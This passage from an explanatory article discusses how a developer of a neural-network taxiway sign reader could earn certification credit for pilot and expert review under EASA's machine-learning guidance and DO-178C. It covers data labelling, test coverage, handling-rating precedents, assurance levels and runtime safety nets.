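| Peer review of the test procedures | 1 |
| Peer review of the test results | 1 |
| Work on the model in place of the final code | 4 |
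| Architecture | 5 |

The team relied on peer review alone for seven of the 14 objectives it met directly. Only one of those seven reviews covered the networks' outputs. The paper calls the reviewers peers, mentions no pilots among them, and does not report how many outputs they examined or how often they disagreed. The study therefore shows how a developer can claim the objective, but provides no evidence that such a review finds errors.

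The study's detailed table gives the architecture as the justification for only four of the five objectives credited to it. Those four cover tracing, unplanned requirements and test coverage. The fifth concerns how software components exchange data and control each other. According to the table, conventional analysis could meet it, but the team left that work out. The second network does not supply the missing evidence for the other four, and nobody can trace its weights either. The monitor only makes it less likely that an unexplained error reaches the crew, and if both networks misread the same snow-covered sign in the same way, it passes the error on.

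Reviewers also compared a sample of the images with the requirements they were supposed to meet. Before this review, the team tagged each image file with its airport, weather, time of day and other conditions, and software counted the images for each requirement. In the printed table, the four times of day add up to all 552 images, but the four kinds of weather add up to only 480. A reviewer could spot a gap like this from the table alone, but a wrong tag is harder to find. If five of the 48 snow images had the wrong tag, a reviewer who opened ten of the 48 at random would have a 29% chance of missing all five. The paper doesn't give the size of its sample.

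### What EASA asks experts to do

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It sets out objectives and, for many of them, an "anticipated" means of compliance. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can apply the paper to an aircraft project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle a question that the existing rules don't cover.

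Experts have a clear role in objective DA-07, under which the developer validates the requirements, including the operational design domain. EASA expects "appropriate subject matter experts" to review whether the operating conditions and their ranges are correct and complete, and how the conditions depend on each other. It describes these people as experts in integrating the affected system and in developing its machine-learning part. The objective doesn't require a pilot, though one could contribute a lot, especially on conditions that are hard to express in numbers, such as weather or season.

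Under DA-04, the developer sets quality requirements for the data, including how people annotate it, and then ensures under DM-02-SL that the labels meet them. EASA wants developers to take special care in checking the labels because they serve as the truth for the network. It allows developers to outsource the labelling, and these objectives don't specify how many people should label an image, what qualifications they need or how they should settle disagreements. Labelling may be the easiest place for the company to get credit. If its pilots found 30 wrong labels, measured how often they agreed and adjudicated the disputes, all of that is evidence about label quality.

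EASA also relies on expert judgement to decide whether a data set is complete. In *MLEAP*, a 2024 research report for the agency, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested methods for assessing this on three aviation tasks: transcribing controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft and keeping drones from colliding. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods could isolate even some of these factors, and all of them "require rigorous expert analysis", which is partly why experts have a formal role in the assessment.

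Under LM-09, the developer should measure the trained model's performance on the test set and pass the result to the safety assessment. Under LM-10, it should test the model against its requirements. LM-16 then calls for confirmation that this work is complete, including the "correctness of requirements-based verification results, and justification of discrepancies". The wording is almost the same as in DO-331. LM-16 also covers the test procedures, for which Dmitriev and colleagues had found no matching objective in a 2023 version of the guidance. The company could present its pilots' explanations of the mismatches under LM-16 and use the corrected error rate for LM-09. EASA wants the performance figures in a numerical safety assessment to be conservative estimates of how often the system fails, so the company should report the upper end of its range and include the errors that its pilots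 probably missed.

Under LM-16, results should also cover all pairs of operating parameters. The sign reader's data requirements allow 1,296 full combinations but only 166 pairs of values, such as snow with dusk. If 10,000 test images are spread evenly across the combinations, every pair has at least 625 images, and a random sample of 500 outputs would contain about 31 for each of the rarest pairs. The pilots could therefore look at every pair, but not at every full combination.

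Under EASA's explainability objectives, the developer is to identify who besides the end users needs explanations, what they need them for, and which methods will provide them. EASA mentions engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators as the audience, detecting leftover bias as one purpose, and heat maps as an example of a method. But the objectives don't include a test of whether people can use the chosen method to find a fault, and in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, people mostly couldn't unless they already knew what to look for.

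EASA's objective CO-05 comes closest to giving pilots a formal role. Under it, the developer documents how it uses end users' input. As a means of compliance, EASA expects end-user representatives to take part in "planning, design, validation, verification and certification/approval". Pilots are the end users of a cockpit system, so the company can cite this objective when it explains why pilots did the reviewing. Another company could probably satisfy it by letting pilots try the display in a simulator. EASA's human-factors guidance also calls for user testing, but its aim is to prevent people from making mistakes with the system. No objective for learning assurance or explainability calls for pilots to review the network's outputs.

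At first, EASA will also accept only applications whose machine-learning constituents (the parts of the system that contain the networks) have no items at levels A or B, the two most critical levels. It also rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a constituent. If the two networks in the level C sign reader belong to one constituent, the developer therefore can't treat them as level D. If they are separate constituents, the safety analysis may assign them different levels, which might still allow the developer to argue for level D.

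### The rules in late 2026

In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, EASA proposed turning this guidance into formal, detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications would first apply to the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the Act, and EASA wants to be able to extend the framework to others. The notice isn't binding, because EASA collects comments before deciding on a final text. EASA also plans a second proposal to add the specifications to the rules for individual parts of aviation.

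The notice responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, one of which is human oversight. In the Act, this means oversight by people while the system is in use, so an expert review before approval, such as a pilot's examination of the network, would not satisfy the requirement.

EUROCAE and SAE have been preparing a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019, and it is still a draft. Once it is published, regulators must also recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance, as EASA and the FAA have done with DO-178C, before it can settle what credit a review earns.

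The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance contains guiding principles, not a list of objectives for developers to meet. The agency wants to begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can.

For now, the company has to agree with the regulator on credit for expert review in each project. EASA expects a plan for learning assurance at the start, and Dmitriev and colleagues note that DO-178C lets developers use their plans to address matters the standard doesn't cover. The company should describe its review in these plans: who the pilots are, which outputs they will see, what counts as an error, which objective the result supports and what result would mean rejection. If the regulator thinks three pilots are too few, the company can still add more. A review presented only after it has gone well is less convincing, because the company could have chosen the criteria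 to fit the outcome.

### What test pilots' ratings can and can't justify

Aviation has long accepted pilots' judgements as evidence of how an aircraft handles. The best-known method is the Cooper–Harper scale, which George Cooper and Robert Harper published in a 1969 NASA report. The test team sets standards for desired and merely adequate performance, and a test pilot then flies a defined task, such as staying within a set distance of the approach path. Afterwards, the pilot answers a fixed series of questions about whether the aircraft is controllable, whether the pilot can achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. Each answer narrows the range of possible ratings, and the pilot then chooses one from 1, for excellent handling, to 10, which means the pilot would lose control during some part of the task. The pilot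 also explains the rating in comments, which help engineers identify what to change.

The company could build a similar scale for network errors. For each wrong output, a pilot might answer these questions in order:

- If the crew believed this output, would the aircraft still be safe?
- If not, would the crew notice the error in time?
- If they noticed it, could they deal with it without neglecting anything else?

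If the network reports a holding-position sign as a direction sign, its output fails on the first question. The answer to the second may depend on whether the crew can see the sign through the windscreen. Ratings based on these questions are easier to compare than labels such as "minor" or "serious", which each pilot may understand differently.

The Cooper–Harper scale is a good precedent for letting pilots judge whether an output is useful, timely or dangerous, but a weaker one for letting them judge whether it is correct. A handling test is partly meant to measure the pilot's workload, and there is no better instrument for that than the pilot. The wording on a sign doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a survey of the airport could be a better authority on it. A test pilot also experiences the whole task, whereas a reviewer would need a simulator, or at least a video, to judge whether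 a warning comes early enough.

Test teams can also learn a lot from a limited number of flights. An aircraft's handling usually changes gradually with speed, weight and balance, so a team can fly the extremes and some points in between. The team also knows from aerodynamics where to expect sudden changes, such as near a stall. It has no such assurance with a network, because the network may give different answers for two images that look the same to a person. Good ratings on 20 selected images are therefore much weaker evidence about the images in between.

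### Should a network take a check ride?

Certifying a network seems easier if the regulator treats it as a pilot rather than as software. Nobody traces a student pilot's ability to read a sign to particular brain cells. Students pass a written test, log the required hours and take a check ride, a flight on which an examiner watches them perform selected tasks. If this is good enough for the person in command of the aircraft, the argument goes, an expert examination should be good enough for a network that only reads signs. Durand and colleagues take a related view, assessing performance and leaving aside the network's internal workings. EASA also mentions "licensing" an AI-based agent as a longer-term idea.

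In some ways a network is easier to examine than a student. It can answer 10,000 questions overnight, and nerves don't affect its answers. Examiners can also show it dangerous situations without risk and repeat any question with one detail changed.

The main objection is that an examiner relies on knowledge about people in general. A student who reads ten signs correctly at one airport will almost certainly read them at the next one too, even on a darker afternoon, because the student knows letters and colours and understands what the signs are for. Ten correct answers are very weak evidence by themselves, since a candidate who misreads 26% of signs still has a 5% chance of getting all ten right. An examiner can trust those answers because of experience with people, and nobody has comparable experience with networks. The available evidence suggests that networks don't generalise as people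 do. Pei and colleagues' driving network steered into the guardrail when an image was slightly darkened, a change no examiner would think of testing on a human.

People also tend to notice when they are lost. A pilot who can't read a sign can stop and ask the controller, but a network may report the wrong class with a confidence of 0.97. A network's fault is also present in every aircraft that uses it, whereas a poorly trained pilot endangers one aircraft at a time. The check-ride argument seems to personify AI, which one of the principles in the FAA's roadmap says to avoid.

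Good behaviour can count as evidence even when nobody understands the mechanism behind it. But an examination designed for people, such as a pilot's check ride, is far too short for a network and tests the wrong things. A suitable examination would need thousands of independent images from every stated operating condition, as well as deliberately altered images, such as darker copies or versions with gravel in place of grass. That amounts to a held-out test combined with an expert review, and calling it a check ride wouldn't reduce the evidence needed.

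Regular re-examination is a more useful part of the comparison with pilots, who return for checks throughout their careers. A frozen network doesn't change, but airports change their signs and operators start flying to new places. The company could test the approved network on fresh images every year and have pilots review the results. This would fit EASA's guidance, which already expects organisations to keep assessing safety with data recorded in service.

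### Why credit shrinks at higher assurance levels

The same review of the same network can provide a large part of the evidence at level D and only a small part at level A:

| Level | Use of the sign reader | Review of test results under DO-178C | Further protection or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Informs the pilot | Not required | The crew reads the signs too |
| C | Warns the crew or brakes | Required | In the published design, a second network and a monitor |
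| B | Taxis the aircraft by itself | Required | EASA does not accept such applications yet |
| A | Taxis the aircraft by itself | Required, by an independent person | EASA does not accept such applications yet |

An expert review provides the same information at every software level, but the company has to prove much more at the higher levels. Level D mainly requires sound requirements and tests that show the software meets them, and a careful review makes those tests more credible. Level C adds 36 objectives, many of which concern the design and code, and a pilot learns almost nothing about these by reviewing outputs. Levels B and A require more independence and stricter coverage of the code. Their permitted failure rates are also too low to demonstrate with any feasible number of reviewed images.

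Expert review therefore has to be combined with other evidence. EASA's objectives include tests of whether small changes in the image alter the output, tests in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and proof that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one the developers trained. The system must also check during operation that its inputs are within the operational design domain. The pilots' findings can improve some of this work. For instance, if they marked ten signs as unreadable, engineers can check whether the running system detects that such images are unsuitable.

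A company might want to combine manual reviews and automated checks in a single score, such as

S = w × R + (1 − w) × A,

where R is the share of outputs that the pilots approve, A is the share of automated checks that the network passes, and w is the weight given to the pilots. Suppose R is 99.4%, A is 98% and w is 0.5, so the score is 98.7%. A new version of the network then misreads 60 more signs out of 10,000, all of them holding-position signs in snow. R falls to 98.8% and the score to 98.4%. The score has hardly moved, although the network may now be unusable in winter. It is safer to set a separate limit for each kind of serious error and to reject any version that exceeds one of them, however well it does otherwise.

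Combining the two methods can also lead the company to overestimate how many errors it finds. If pilots miss 20% of errors and an automated check misses 30%, the two together miss 6% if their misses are independent. If both miss the same half-hidden signs, together they could miss as many as 20%. A combined score is still useful for deciding which outputs to check again, where a mistake does less harm.

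When a developer can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability, EASA proposes an additional layer of protection, which it calls a safety net. A monitor checks the network's output while the system runs, and a traditional backup takes over if something is wrong. EASA considers a safety net more likely to be necessary when the system is more critical or has more authority.

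For the sign reader, a safety net could compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the airport and warn the crew before they reach any holding position they aren't cleared to cross, whatever the network reads. Engineers could write this as conventional software and verify it under DO-178C. If the network missed one holding-position sign in 1,000, and the safety net failed in one in 1,000 of those cases, the aircraft would pass about one sign in a million without a warning. The safety net's failure rate has to be based on the situations in which the network fails. Construction work, for example, might cause both to fail if the map is out of date and the temporary signs look unlike any in the training images.

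The pilots' review would help engineers design the safety net, which has to catch the errors the pilots graded as dangerous. The engineers could replay the three misread holding-position signs from the earlier example and check whether the warning sounds. But EASA doesn't let a safety net make up for an incomplete safety assessment, and it wants the assessment to cover the net too. The company therefore still has to establish what each kind of error would do to a taxiing aircraft, and it needs people who know how crews taxi to do that.
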